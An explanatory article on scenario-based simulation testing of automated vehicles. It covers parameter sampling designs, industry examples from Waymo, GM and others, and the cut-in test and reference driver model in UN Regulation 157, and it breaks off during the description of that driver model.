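# Simulation testing of automated vehicles: varying scenario parameters and deciding which runs are informative

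## Scenarios, parameters and simulated runs

Simulation testing of automated vehicles runs driving software in a virtual car, in virtual traffic, many times and under varied conditions, to find out where the software fails. The software is part of an automated driving system, which is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, within stated limits, while engaged. Those limits are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. The car that the system controls is called the ego vehicle.

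Developers test new versions in simulation before releasing them, and regulators have begun to rely on the results. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules for automated driving require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises a validation scheme that combines virtual, track and real-world testing.

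### Why road mileage is not enough

The obvious way to learn whether a system drives safely is to send it into traffic and count the crashes. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far a test fleet would have to go. American drivers in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a death, the probability of getting through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times. The fleet has to keep going until a system merely as safe as people would have had only a 5% chance of so clean a record:

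n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Even if nobody died during the test, a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. The same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers.

Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is enough to show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The total nearly equals the RAND minimum but is still too small for a statistically significant result on deaths. It also pools many software releases, because splitting it would weaken the statistics. Waymo uses other methods to judge whether a new release is ready for the road.

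Software changes make it even harder to rely on mileage before release. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a technical fault, has a stopping rule equivalent to the RAND calculation. The required amount of driving is −ln(α) divided by the highest acceptable rate of hazardous events, where α is the tolerated risk of a false pass. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that if a hazardous event occurs during the test, the developer may have to modify the system and start a new test, depending on the event's severity. Simply driving further would raise the risk of a false pass above α.

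A simulated crash hurts nobody, many computers can run tests at once, and a developer can test repaired software in the same scenario that the old version failed. Simulation can also skip uneventful driving. Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* that long stretches of a motorway journey contain no event at all. Even some events are worthless as tests. For example, a car that cuts in far ahead and is pulling away requires no response from the software behind it. Simulating individual scenarios does not by itself produce a crash rate, and Riedmaier and colleagues regarded the step from judging individual scenarios to judging overall safety as one of the key challenges of the scenario-based approach.

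### One pedestrian crossing at three levels

Safety experts discuss test scenarios in words, engineers want measurable requirements, and simulators accept only exact numbers. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) therefore defined three levels of description in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. The German research project PEGASUS used the same terms for these levels and made them familiar to much of the field.

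A functional scenario describes the situation in plain language, for example "the ego vehicle approaches a zebra crossing on a straight road, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb and crosses in front of it". A logical scenario describes the same situation as a set of parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario assigns one value to every parameter and is the only one of the three that a simulator can run.

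| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 5 to 15 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Distance to the crossing when the pedestrian steps off the kerb | 10 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Walking speed | 0.5 to 2.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Gap between the kerb and the path of the ego vehicle | 1 to 3 m | 1.5 m |

The 8 m/s and 20 m figures come from a pedestrian example in *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020); the other figures are illustrative. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) represents a logical scenario as a set of pairs (ψᵢ, [aᵢ, bᵢ]), where ψᵢ is a parameter and aᵢ and bᵢ are its lower and upper limits. A concrete scenario replaces each range with a single value xᵢ from that range.

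Menzel and colleagues also allowed a range to have a probability distribution, so that common values count for more than rare ones, and allowed conditions that link parameters. In their example, a car follows a truck round a motorway bend, and the truck's position must always be ahead of the car's. More recent work often adds a level between the functional and the logical. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) call this level "abstract" in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*. It formally states what has to happen, such as the pedestrian entering the crossing while the car is still approaching, and software then works out suitable positions and movements.

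The choice of parameters matters as much as their ranges, because it determines which failures a test can find. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) describes a pedestrian crossing by the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, the two edges of the crossing and the pedestrian's speed. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) fixes the walking speed at 1 m/s and instead varies when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. Software that drives on as soon as a pedestrian pauses would fail only in a scenario that includes a pause. The example in the table has no pause either. It also does not vary the road, the traffic lights, temporary works or the weather. These are four of the five layers into which Riedmaier and colleagues sort scenario parameters,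 and the fifth is moving objects.

Each added parameter multiplies the number of possible scenarios. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a machine-learning system that brakes for pedestrians. Its developers generated example images from simulated crossings, combining values for the pedestrian's speed, angle and starting distance to get 4 × 7 × 10 = 280 crossings from the left and another 280 from the right. Ten values for each of the four parameters in the table would give 10,000 concrete scenarios, and ten values for each of eight parameters would give 100 million. Riedmaier and colleagues estimate that a scenario typically lasts about ten seconds, so running all 100 million once would take about 32 years of simulated driving. Developers can pick values from such a space in several ways, from regular grids to adaptive search.

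### A run from start to finish

A run is one execution of a concrete scenario in a simulator. It begins with an initial state that includes the map, the ego vehicle 20 m from the crossing and moving at 8 m/s, and the pedestrian at the kerb. The software under test also needs a goal, such as a point on the far side of the crossing, because without one it would not move the vehicle.

Time then advances in small steps, perhaps a tenth of a second each. At every step the simulator sends the software a description of the car's surroundings, and the software returns a planned path or commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The simulator calculates the car's new position, moves the pedestrian according to the scenario or a model of behaviour, and starts the next step. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* uses a short program to describe the scenario, the LGSVL simulator to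 simulate the world, and Apollo, an openly available driving system, to drive the car.

Bartocci and colleagues record each vehicle's position, speed and lane at every step of a run, in a time-stamped sequence they call a trace. A monitoring program checks the finished trace against the scenario's specification and rejects runs in which the intended situation never occurred. For example, if the ego vehicle drives at only 3 m/s in a pedestrian-crossing scenario, the pedestrian has crossed before it arrives, so the lack of a collision is no evidence of how the software handles people in the road.

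Judging whether a run is safe requires a separate pass/fail rule. According to Menzel and colleagues, a concrete scenario becomes a test case only when someone adds the expected behaviour. The rule may forbid any collision, require a minimum clearance, or require the system to do at least as well as a reference driver model, which simulates a human in the same situation.

### Replay, closed loops and the software's view of the world

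Many scenarios begin as recordings of real traffic, and the easiest way to use a recording is to replay it. Engineers feed the recorded inputs to the software and compare its decisions with what the car did. They can also make this comparison live, in what the industry sometimes calls shadow mode. Production cars then run a new driving function on real sensor data, but the function has no access to steering or brakes.

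Replay becomes unrealistic once the software acts differently from the recorded driver. Suppose the recorded car slowed gently for a pedestrian and a van behind it slowed too. If a new version of the software brakes a second earlier, the van in the simulation still repeats its recorded motion and passes through the ego vehicle. Riedmaier and colleagues point out that, because other road users respond to what the automated vehicle does, shadow-mode results have limited validity wherever its behaviour would have changed theirs.

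In a closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. If the car brakes, the simulator puts it further back at the next step and recomputes its view of the crossing. Some simulations close the loop only for the ego vehicle and keep everyone else on recorded paths. This works for a second or two, but then fails because the van cannot react to what the car does. Other simulations give the van and the pedestrian behaviour models so that they can react. The test result then depends on those models as well as on the software, and track tests are needed to check whether simulated encounters match real ones.

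Testers also have to choose what input the simulator gives the software. It can produce artificial camera images or laser-scanner readings, from which the system has to detect the pedestrian itself, or it can supply a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. The list takes less computation and isolates the planning software, but it removes all perception errors from the test. The SMIRK developers gave their simulated pedestrians eight appearances, including a child and a construction worker, because a camera-based detector may recognise one and miss another. An object list would not include these differences in appearance.

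This difference affects how to read published results. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 runs over 936 hours with the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The estimated crash rate was 0.00416 per mile, roughly 2,000 times that of an average human driver. The module received perfect information about surrounding objects and traffic lights throughout, so none of those crashes resulted from failing to detect a pedestrian. The rate also excludes any crashes that faulty perception would have caused.

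### Measuring how close it came

A pass or fail result discards most of what a run records. Three simple measures give a graded result instead, and the crossing in the table can illustrate all of them. Assume the software reacts one second after the pedestrian steps off the kerb and then brakes at a constant 6 m/s².

Time to collision is the distance to another road user divided by the closing speed. At the start it is 20 / 8 = 2.5 seconds, counting distance along the road. During the second before braking, the car covers 8 m and the value falls to 12 / 8 = 1.5 seconds. It then rises, so 1.5 seconds is the minimum for the run. The measure gives early warning, but it assumes that speeds stay constant. If a car follows two metres behind another at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the measure shows no danger despite the small gap.

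Minimum clearance, the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and the other road user during the run, detects that case. From 8 m/s the car needs 8² / (2 × 6) = 5.3 m to stop. It has already travelled 8 m, so it stops 20 − 8 − 5.3 = 6.7 m short of the pedestrian's path, and the pedestrian crosses in front of it.

Clearance is zero in every collision, so impact speed measures severity instead. If the initial speed rises to 14 m/s and nothing else changes, the car covers 14 m before it brakes and has 6 m left. Its speed on reaching the pedestrian is the square root of 14² − 2 × 6 × 6, or about 11 m/s (40 km/h). At an initial 11 m/s, the car would still hit the pedestrian, but at 3.6 m/s (13 km/h). A rule that records only whether a collision occurred would count the two runs as equal.

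### Three meanings of "informative"

There are far more concrete scenarios than anyone can run, so developers look for the informative ones. "Informative" has at least three meanings, which lead to different choices of scenario.

For an engineer hunting faults, a run is informative if it reveals a new failure. Once the car has hit the pedestrian at 14 m/s, another collision at 14.1 m/s adds almost nothing, since the cause is the same late braking. A collision at 8 m/s with a pedestrian who pauses halfway would be much more informative. Riedmaier and colleagues use "falsification" for the search for a scenario that violates the safety requirements, and "testing" for checking a chosen finite set of scenarios. Finding no failures with either method does not prove the system safe across its whole operational design domain.

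When the goal is to estimate a quantity, a run is informative if it narrows the estimate, whether or not the car crashes. Suppose the quantity is the speed at which this system begins to hit the pedestrian. If the system passes at 8 m/s and fails at 14 m/s, the limit lies somewhere in that 6 m/s range, and a run at 11 m/s halves the range. Under the assumptions above, the true limit is about 10.6 m/s. If the quantity is instead how often the system will crash in ordinary traffic, the estimate also depends on how often each situation occurs, so a dramatic failure in a situation that almost never arises on the road may hardly change it.

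A run can also be informative because it shows a difference between two systems. A second version of the software that reacts in half a second instead of one avoids the pedestrian at initial speeds up to about 12.8 m/s. Below 10.6 m/s both versions stop in time, and above 12.8 m/s both collide, so if runs are judged only by whether a collision occurs, only the speeds in between show which version is better. A developer comparing releases would choose runs in that range, and so would a regulator comparing a system with a reference driver.

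## One recorded left turn turned into thousands of variations

At the corner of South Longmore Street and West Southern Avenue in Mesa, Arizona, a flashing yellow arrow lets drivers turn left when there is a gap in the oncoming traffic. Turning too early puts the car in the path of an oncoming one, and waiting too long frustrates the drivers behind. Waymo's *How simulation turns one flashing yellow light into thousands of hours* (2017) describes how, after one of the company's cars met this signal, its engineers rebuilt the intersection in a simulator with identical dimensions, lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. They could then test every new version of the software on the same turn under the same conditions, and they taught it to inch forward and slot in after the oncoming traffic.

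The engineers then varied the scene, which they called fuzzing. In software testing, fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs to see whether it breaks. The engineers changed the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the traffic lights, and checked whether the car still picked a safe gap. They could also add vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists that had never been at the intersection, or simulate motorcyclists riding between lanes and joggers zigzagging across the street. Waymo did not say which ranges it used or how many variations ended in failure. *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*, a magazine report from the same year, describes similar work on a Texas roundabout that one of the cars had struggled with. The company built a lookalike at a test site, digitised it, and could turn a single car cutting off another into thousands of scenarios.

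Developers still work this way. *Solving the Autonomous Trucking Validation Challenge* (Yuan, 2025) describes how PlusAI, a developer of driverless trucks, takes one situation and varies the traffic, weather, time of day and sensor effects such as glare. Kodiak AI's *The virtual road ahead* starts with a car that suddenly pulled over on a Texas motorway. A truck should change lanes to give the car room, so the engineers put a simulated vehicle in the lane the truck needed, to find out whether the truck would behave the same if that vehicle was three feet ahead of it or five feet behind.

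General Motors also bases some scenarios on real events. In one, a motorcyclist rode between lanes, and GM's engineers added fog. When a potential failure appears in simulation, the company reruns the original scenario and "every variation we can generate" (Ali, 2025, *GM's path to full autonomy*). GM's *Building the driver of the future* puts the simulated total at roughly 100 years of human driving a day.

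Waymo's simulated fleet drove up to 8 million miles a day in 2017. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI model, the Critic, that checks tens of billions of simulated miles a week for bad driving, hundreds of times the 2017 rate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that lets engineers set the weather and time of day with a text prompt, then generates matching camera and laser-scanner data. But even at this scale, nobody can run every variation of a busy intersection, as a small calculation shows.

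### Counting the combinations

The following sweep of the Mesa turn is a constructed example, and none of its values come from Waymo.

| Parameter | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the oncoming cars | 8 to 24 m/s in steps of 2 m/s | 9 |
| Gap between two oncoming cars | 3 to 9 s in steps of 0.5 s | 13 |
| Time at which a pedestrian steps off the kerb | 0 to 4 s in steps of 0.5 s | 9 |
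| Walking speed | 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 or 2.0 m/s | 4 |
| Light | day, dusk or night | 3 |
| Number of cyclists | 0 to 5 | 6 |

Multiplying the last column gives 9 × 13 × 9 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 75,816 runs. If each run covers 30 seconds of driving and the simulator works in real time, the sweep takes about 632 processor-hours, or 38 minutes on a thousand processors. That is manageable for one intersection, but Waymo had counted more than 60 intersections with flashing yellow arrows in neighbouring Chandler alone. Sweeping 60 of them would take about 38,000 processor-hours for every new version of the software.

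Unlike the other five parameters, the number of cyclists changes how many parameters a run has, because each cyclist adds a position and a speed. A run without cyclists has five parameters to set, and a run with five cyclists has fifteen. The sweep stays at 75,816 runs only because it uses one arrangement of cyclists for each count, so every run with three cyclists uses the same three positions and speeds.

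Suppose instead that the cycle lane has five starting places, each either empty or holding one cyclist who rides at one of four speeds. Each place then has five possible states, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 arrangements, 640 of them with three cyclists. Combining these with the 12,636 settings of the other parameters gives 39,487,500 runs, which would take about 329,000 processor-hours, or 37.5 years on one processor.

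Varying the number of any type of road user also adds combinations. Aurora's *Virtual testing the invisible accelerator* (2020) gives the number of pedestrians at a crossing as an example of something to vary. Some of the oncoming cars may be automated too. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) point out that tests of a single automated vehicle miss dangerous behaviour that arises between several, but that including several makes the explosion in combinations worse.

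Writing the scenarios is the easy part. Aurora's *Scaling Simulation* (2021) describes rules that pick suitable stretches of motorway from a map and then vary the type, position, speed, behaviour and number of the surrounding road users. These rules produced more than 100,000 scenarios in a few hours for motorway merges alone.

Faster simulators only partly make up for the growing number of variations. *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) describes Boxworld, an abstract environment in which General Motors trains driving software at that speed. The 39.5 million runs would take under seven hours there. However, Boxworld includes only essentials such as positions, speeds and the rules of the road, so it could not be used to test whether a camera detects a cyclist at dusk. Adding seven parameters with five values each would also multiply the number of runs by 5⁷, or 78,125,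 which is more than the 50,000-fold speed-up can offset.

### Fixed steps and random draws

ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of an industry standard for describing scenarios, lists three ways to pick values from a range, which are in predefined steps, from a distribution function, or at random. The table uses predefined steps, and running all its combinations is called a grid or a full factorial design. The results are easy to read because an engineer can hold the other parameters constant and see at which gap the outcome changes.

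A grid runs every combination of the listed values but tests nothing between them. If the software misjudges only gaps between 5.1 and 5.4 seconds, all 75,816 runs miss the fault, because the tested gaps jump from 5.0 to 5.5. Halving the step would catch it but would nearly double the number of runs, and doing the same for every numerical parameter would multiply that number many times over.

When only one parameter is in doubt, the computing required hardly matters, and the result can decide where vehicles may drive. In April 2025 Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, paused its driverless vehicles after an incident. In its recall report, Zoox told NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, that simulation and analysis had confirmed the fault occurred only above 40 mph. It then resumed service in areas with maximum speeds below 40 mph, leaving out the faster Las Vegas routes. Zoox depends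 heavily on such evidence. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that the company's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so Zoox could not build up millions of supervised miles in it as Waymo had with its cars.

Random sampling can test values that fixed steps would skip. In ViSTA, a test framework for a 2021 competition, people designed the manoeuvres and could enter any parameter as a distribution (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2021). The software then drew the values, because setting each one by hand was tedious. In the Mesa example, about 150 of 3,000 random runs would have gaps between 5.1 and 5.4 seconds, since that band makes up 5% of the range.

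As in the RAND mileage calculation, the chances multiply: if failures fill a share p of the parameter space, n independent random runs all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a region that fills 0.1% of the space and 3,000 runs, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So 3,000 runs, which take 25 processor-hours, miss such a region about 5% of the time. The formula does not contain the number of parameters, which makes random sampling attractive when there are many, but that number still affects p. A region that spans a quarter of the range of each of five parameters fills 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, of the space. If the failure also requires a cyclist to be in a particular quarter of the cycle lane and moving at a speed in a particular quarter of the speed range, the share falls to 0.006%, and 3,000 runs miss the region 83% of the time.

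### Latin hypercube sampling

Values drawn at random tend to cluster, leaving parts of a parameter's range untested. If the oncoming vehicle's speed is drawn at random for nine runs, about three of nine equal speed bands will be empty on average. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this. For n runs, the software divides each parameter's range into n equal slices and draws one value from each. It then shuffles each parameter's list of values separately and uses the first value from every list for the first run, the second values for the second run, and so on.

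With 3,000 runs, each 0.002-second slice of the range of gaps contains exactly one run, and walking speed and all other numerical parameters are spread just as evenly. If the result depends mainly on one parameter, or on several whose effects simply add up, an average over these runs is more precise than one over ordinary random draws.

The guarantee covers each parameter separately, so a short gap may never occur together with a fast oncoming car. The method is hardly better than random sampling at finding a small failure region that depends on five parameters at once. The engineer also has to fix the number of runs in advance, because that number determines the slices. Unlike adaptive search algorithms, all of these designs choose later runs without using the results of earlier ones.

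### Covering every pair

Combinatorial designs, also called covering arrays, are based on the idea that many failures need only two conditions to coincide, such as a short gap and a pedestrian who sets off late. In a pairwise design, every value of each parameter appears with every value of every other parameter in at least one run. The Mesa table contains 772 such pairs of values, and each run covers 15 of them because its six parameters form 15 pairs.

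The design needs at least 117 runs, because the 13 gaps and 9 oncoming speeds form 117 pairs and each run can contain only one of them. The exact number depends on how well the software fits the remaining pairs into the same runs. At 30 seconds each, 117 runs take just under an hour, compared with 632 hours for the full grid. Extra parameters with few values add few runs, as long as their pairs fit into runs the design already needs.

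Pairwise designs can miss a failure that needs three particular values. Suppose the car accepts a gap, starts to turn, and then has to stop across the oncoming lane because a pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing. Whether the oncoming car hits it depends on the gap, the oncoming speed and the pedestrian's timing together. These three parameters have 13 × 9 × 9 = 1,053 combinations, and 117 runs cover at most one in nine of them. Covering every triple would take at least 1,053 runs. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes covering pairs or triples only among the influential parameters and adding runs at boundary values.

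A design's measured coverage depends heavily on whether the engineer counts each parameter's values separately or counts their combinations. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the ego vehicle's speed into 7 bins, the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed into 5, the approach angle into 8 and the initial distance into 9, and reports 100% coverage of each after more than 1,000 runs. Nine well-chosen runs would have been enough to cover every bin. The bins form 2,520 combinations, though, and 1,000 runs can cover at most 40% of them.

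*WM-Cov* (2026) uses a stricter score that includes pairs, because failures in automated driving often arise from the interaction of context and behaviour:

Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair

Here Cov_d is the share of categories exercised in dimension d, w_d is the weight of that dimension, Cov_pair is the share of selected pairs exercised, and α balances the two parts. Choosing the weights and categories still takes judgement. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the objection that combinatorial testing has no systematic way to determine which coverage is meaningful.

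A covering array also needs a list of values, so on its own it misses unlisted values, as a grid does. An earlier experiment by Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues, in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, suggests a remedy. They tested adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to that of the car ahead, and planted faults in 50 copies of the software to see how many each set of scenarios would expose. Experts had divided each continuous parameter into three ranges and picked a representative value for each. Covering every range and option once took 7 scenarios, and covering every pair took 80.

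The 80 scenarios exposed clearly more faults when the software drew a random value within each range than when it used the experts' values. Thirty scenarios that covered pairs of the discrete choices and drew the continuous values from their full ranges did about as well as the 80 with expert values. One reason the expert values did worse is that a speed that represents its range well on a straight road may be a poor choice for a sharp bend. The experiment covered one driver assistance function, so it gives little indication of how large the benefit would be when testing a complete driving system at an intersection.

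*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) separates the static part of a test, such as the road layout, from the movements of other road users. Combinatorial designs can generate the layouts. The movements can vary in too many ways to test exhaustively, and most research on them concentrates on a much smaller set of critical scenarios. Waymo keeps a fixed set of collision avoidance tests alongside its variations of recorded drives.

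### Drawing from measured traffic

None of the designs so far accounts for how often a situation occurs on the road. In a grid, an oncoming car at 24 m/s gets as many runs as one at 14 m/s, even if hardly anyone drives at 24 m/s there. In 2021 Waymo introduced SimulationCity, a simulator that samples the actions of other road users from statistical distributions of real behaviour. According to Waymo's *Simulation City*, the data came from more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, American crash records and a study of ordinary drivers.

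Waymo gives the example of a car that follows too closely at an intersection. In a randomly chosen case, the tailgating driver will probably brake in time, but sometimes the driver is distracted and does not. Waymo wants to know how likely each outcome is and how its own car handles it. The company says that as the number of variations grows, the distribution of simulated outcomes converges with the one it observes on the road.

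If the distributions and behaviour models are right, the share of runs that fail estimates how often the system would fail in traffic. Neither a grid nor a pairwise design can provide that estimate. But most runs are uneventful. If one tailgater in 10,000 failed to brake in time, 3,000 draws would include no such driver 74% of the time. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call the shortage of safety-critical events in recordings of ordinary driving the "curse of rarity". Waymo therefore also uses SimulationCity to create risky events on purpose.

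SimulationCity also simulates whole journeys, from a 20-minute taxi ride across San Francisco to an 11-hour truck trip from Phoenix to Dallas. A short scenario like the Mesa turn tests one skill and always begins from a state chosen by an engineer. On a whole trip, the car's earlier decisions determine its lane and speed when it reaches an intersection. Waymo can also measure travel time and energy use over the trip. For places where it has no data on behaviour, the company combines a map with what it has learned elsewhere. The results there depend on how closely local drivers resemble those in the recordings.

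### Linked and impossible values

Correct measurements can still mislead if engineers sample each parameter independently. Suppose, again as a constructed example, that traffic at the Mesa intersection is dense half of the time, with speeds of 8 to 12 m/s and gaps of 3 to 4 seconds. The rest of the time it is light, with speeds of 16 to 24 m/s and gaps of 6 to 9 seconds. Drawing the speed and the gap independently would give a quarter of the runs a fast car and a short gap, a combination that never occurred in the recordings. The speeds and gaps would each match the measurements, but the failure rate could be far too high.

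Drawing both values from the same recorded moment preserves the link between them, but it also excludes the fast car with the short gap, which is physically possible. A search for faults should include such combinations, while an estimate of the crash rate should weight them by how often they occur in traffic.

Other combinations cannot happen at all. ASAM gives the example of a car that accelerates from a standstill to 60 km/h in 24 seconds while moving from the 50 m mark to the 250 m mark. These values are consistent, because with steady acceleration the car averages 30 km/h and covers exactly 200 m. ASAM then replaces each value with a range, and the ranges allow impossible combinations. In one, the car accelerates from 0 to 40 km/h while moving from the 25 m mark to the 350 m mark. To cover 325 m in 24 seconds, it would have to average 49 km/h, which is more than its final speed. The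 remedy is to choose some of the values freely and calculate the rest, since, as ASAM notes, driving at 5 km/h for 2 seconds determines the distance covered.

Some combinations are possible but uninformative. In the Mesa sweep, suppose the pedestrian has to walk 6 m to reach the car's path and the car gets there between 4 and 6 seconds into the run. Only 12 of the 36 combinations of start time and walking speed bring the pedestrian there in that window. In the other two thirds, 50,544 of the 75,816 runs, the pedestrian arrives too early or too late to test how the car reacts. Choosing the pedestrian's arrival time and calculating the start time from it would avoid most of these runs. In closed-loop simulation, the car may still wait for a later gap and change the timing, so engineers often use a trigger that starts the pedestrian when the car reaches a certain point.

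In *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Glasmacher, Sonntag and Eckstein calculated positions this way for two vehicles whose paths cross at a German intersection. They first drew the vehicles' speeds and then, whenever possible, placed each vehicle to reach the crossing point after a set time. With the other vehicle at a constant speed, this gave 6,804 concrete scenarios. In a second version, the other vehicle adjusted its speed to provoke a collision, but only up to a certain point, and varying that point tripled the number to 20,412. In a third version, the other vehicle kept adjusting its speed and its maximum acceleration varied, which gave 27,216 scenarios. Testing eight variants of the system under test in every scenario took 435,456 runs.

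The third version generally produced the most collisions. When the system had no emergency braking, the second version produced more collisions than the constant-speed version. When the system had it, the second version produced fewer, because the other vehicle's attempts to force a collision made some of the crashes easier to prevent by braking. All three versions had the same abstract scenario, in which two vehicles drive straight across each other's paths. Glasmacher and colleagues therefore advise against comparing results from different scenarios without detailed knowledge of their design.

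## The motorway cut-in test in UN Regulation 157

Scenario parameters gain legal force when a regulator bases a pass/fail rule on them. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, call UN Regulation 157 of 2021 the first global regulation on approving automated driving systems. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways without driver input and ask the driver to take over when the system reaches its limits. The original text allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

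Under the amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a reference driver model, which simulates a competent and careful human, avoids it. Collisions that the simulated driver fails to avoid count as unpreventable, although automated systems are expected to avoid some of these too. Waymo applies the same idea with its own model, NIEON.

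Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describe alternative ways to set safety requirements for automated vehicles. A regulator could fix an acceptable accident rate, but manufacturers would struggle to prove that they meet it. It could test a set list of scenarios and weight each result by how often the scenario occurs. It could also prescribe how the car must drive, but this risks forcing poor designs on manufacturers. Regulation 157 mostly defines situations in which a system must avoid a crash. Authorities can check this fairly easily, but they can infer little from a pass about how many accidents the system will prevent on the road.

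### Four numbers and a lane change

The regulation identifies three critical situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead swerves away and reveals an obstacle, or a car ahead brakes suddenly. In the cut-in, a slower car in the next lane moves over in front of the ego vehicle. The main parameters of this scenario are the two cars' speeds, the initial gap between them and the other car's sideways speed. The regulation also lists other parameters, including lane width, road friction, lighting and weather.

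Alms, Couéraud and Wagner at the German Aerospace Center partly reproduced the regulation's cut-in results in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (2024), using the ranges below. The example in the last column is invented.

| Parameter | Range in the grid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 20 to 130 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 10 to 120 km/h | 24 km/h |
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 0 to 60 m | varies |
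| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.1 to 3 m/s | 1 m/s |

The closing speed in the example is 36 km/h, or 10 m/s. As in the German study, the lanes are 3.5 m wide and both cars are 1.9 m wide and 4.3 m long. Each car starts in the middle of its lane, which leaves 1.6 m between their sides.

Some results follow from geometry alone. Alms and colleagues showed that if neither car changes its forward speed, the other car ends up behind the ego vehicle whenever

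sideways speed < sideways distance × closing speed / (gap + length of both cars)

With a 20 m gap, the limit is 1.6 × 10 / 28.6 = 0.56 m/s. Leaving the lengths out of the formula gives a second limit of 0.8 m/s. Between the two limits, the other car hits the side of the ego vehicle. Above 0.8 m/s, the other car arrives in front, and the ego vehicle runs into it from behind unless it brakes in time. A reference driver model is needed mainly for these last cases.

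### The time-to-collision threshold

For cut-ins, the regulation also contains a binding formula that requires no simulation. The system must avoid the collision if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time to collision is taken when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The formula describes a car that holds its speed for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². Braking to eliminate a closing speed v takes a distance of v² / 12, and dividing this by v gives the first term.

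At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 10 / 12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 m. The car closes 3.5 m of this gap before it brakes and 8.3 m while braking. If the gap is larger at that moment, the system must not crash. The formula depends only on the difference in speed, so the same 11.8 m applies to a car travelling at 130 km/h behind one travelling at 94 km/h. Doubling the closing speed to 20 m/s raises the threshold to 2.02 seconds and the gap to 40.3 m.

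The formula applies only if the other car holds a constant speed lower than the ego vehicle's, so it does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. The car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its tyre reaches the measuring point. In the example, the tyre travels 1.1 m sideways to that point in 1.1 seconds. At a sideways speed above about 1.5 m/s, it would take less than 0.72 seconds and the formula would not apply. The system would still have to minimise the risk, but the regulation sets no numerical standard for this.

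The formula has stayed the same since 2021. Four supplements followed the 2023 text, the last in June 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries, they deal with data recording, references to other regulations, electromagnetic interference and the system's own lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposed fifth supplement, which would exempt lane keeping systems already approved under UN Regulation 185, the newer and broader regulation for automated driving systems.

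### The competent and careful driver

The regulation's guidance contains two reference driver models. "Performance model 1", which researchers usually call the competent and careful driver, reacts to an emergency by braking hard.

Cars always wander a little within their lanes, so the model's simulated driver ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver then needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The deceleration takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

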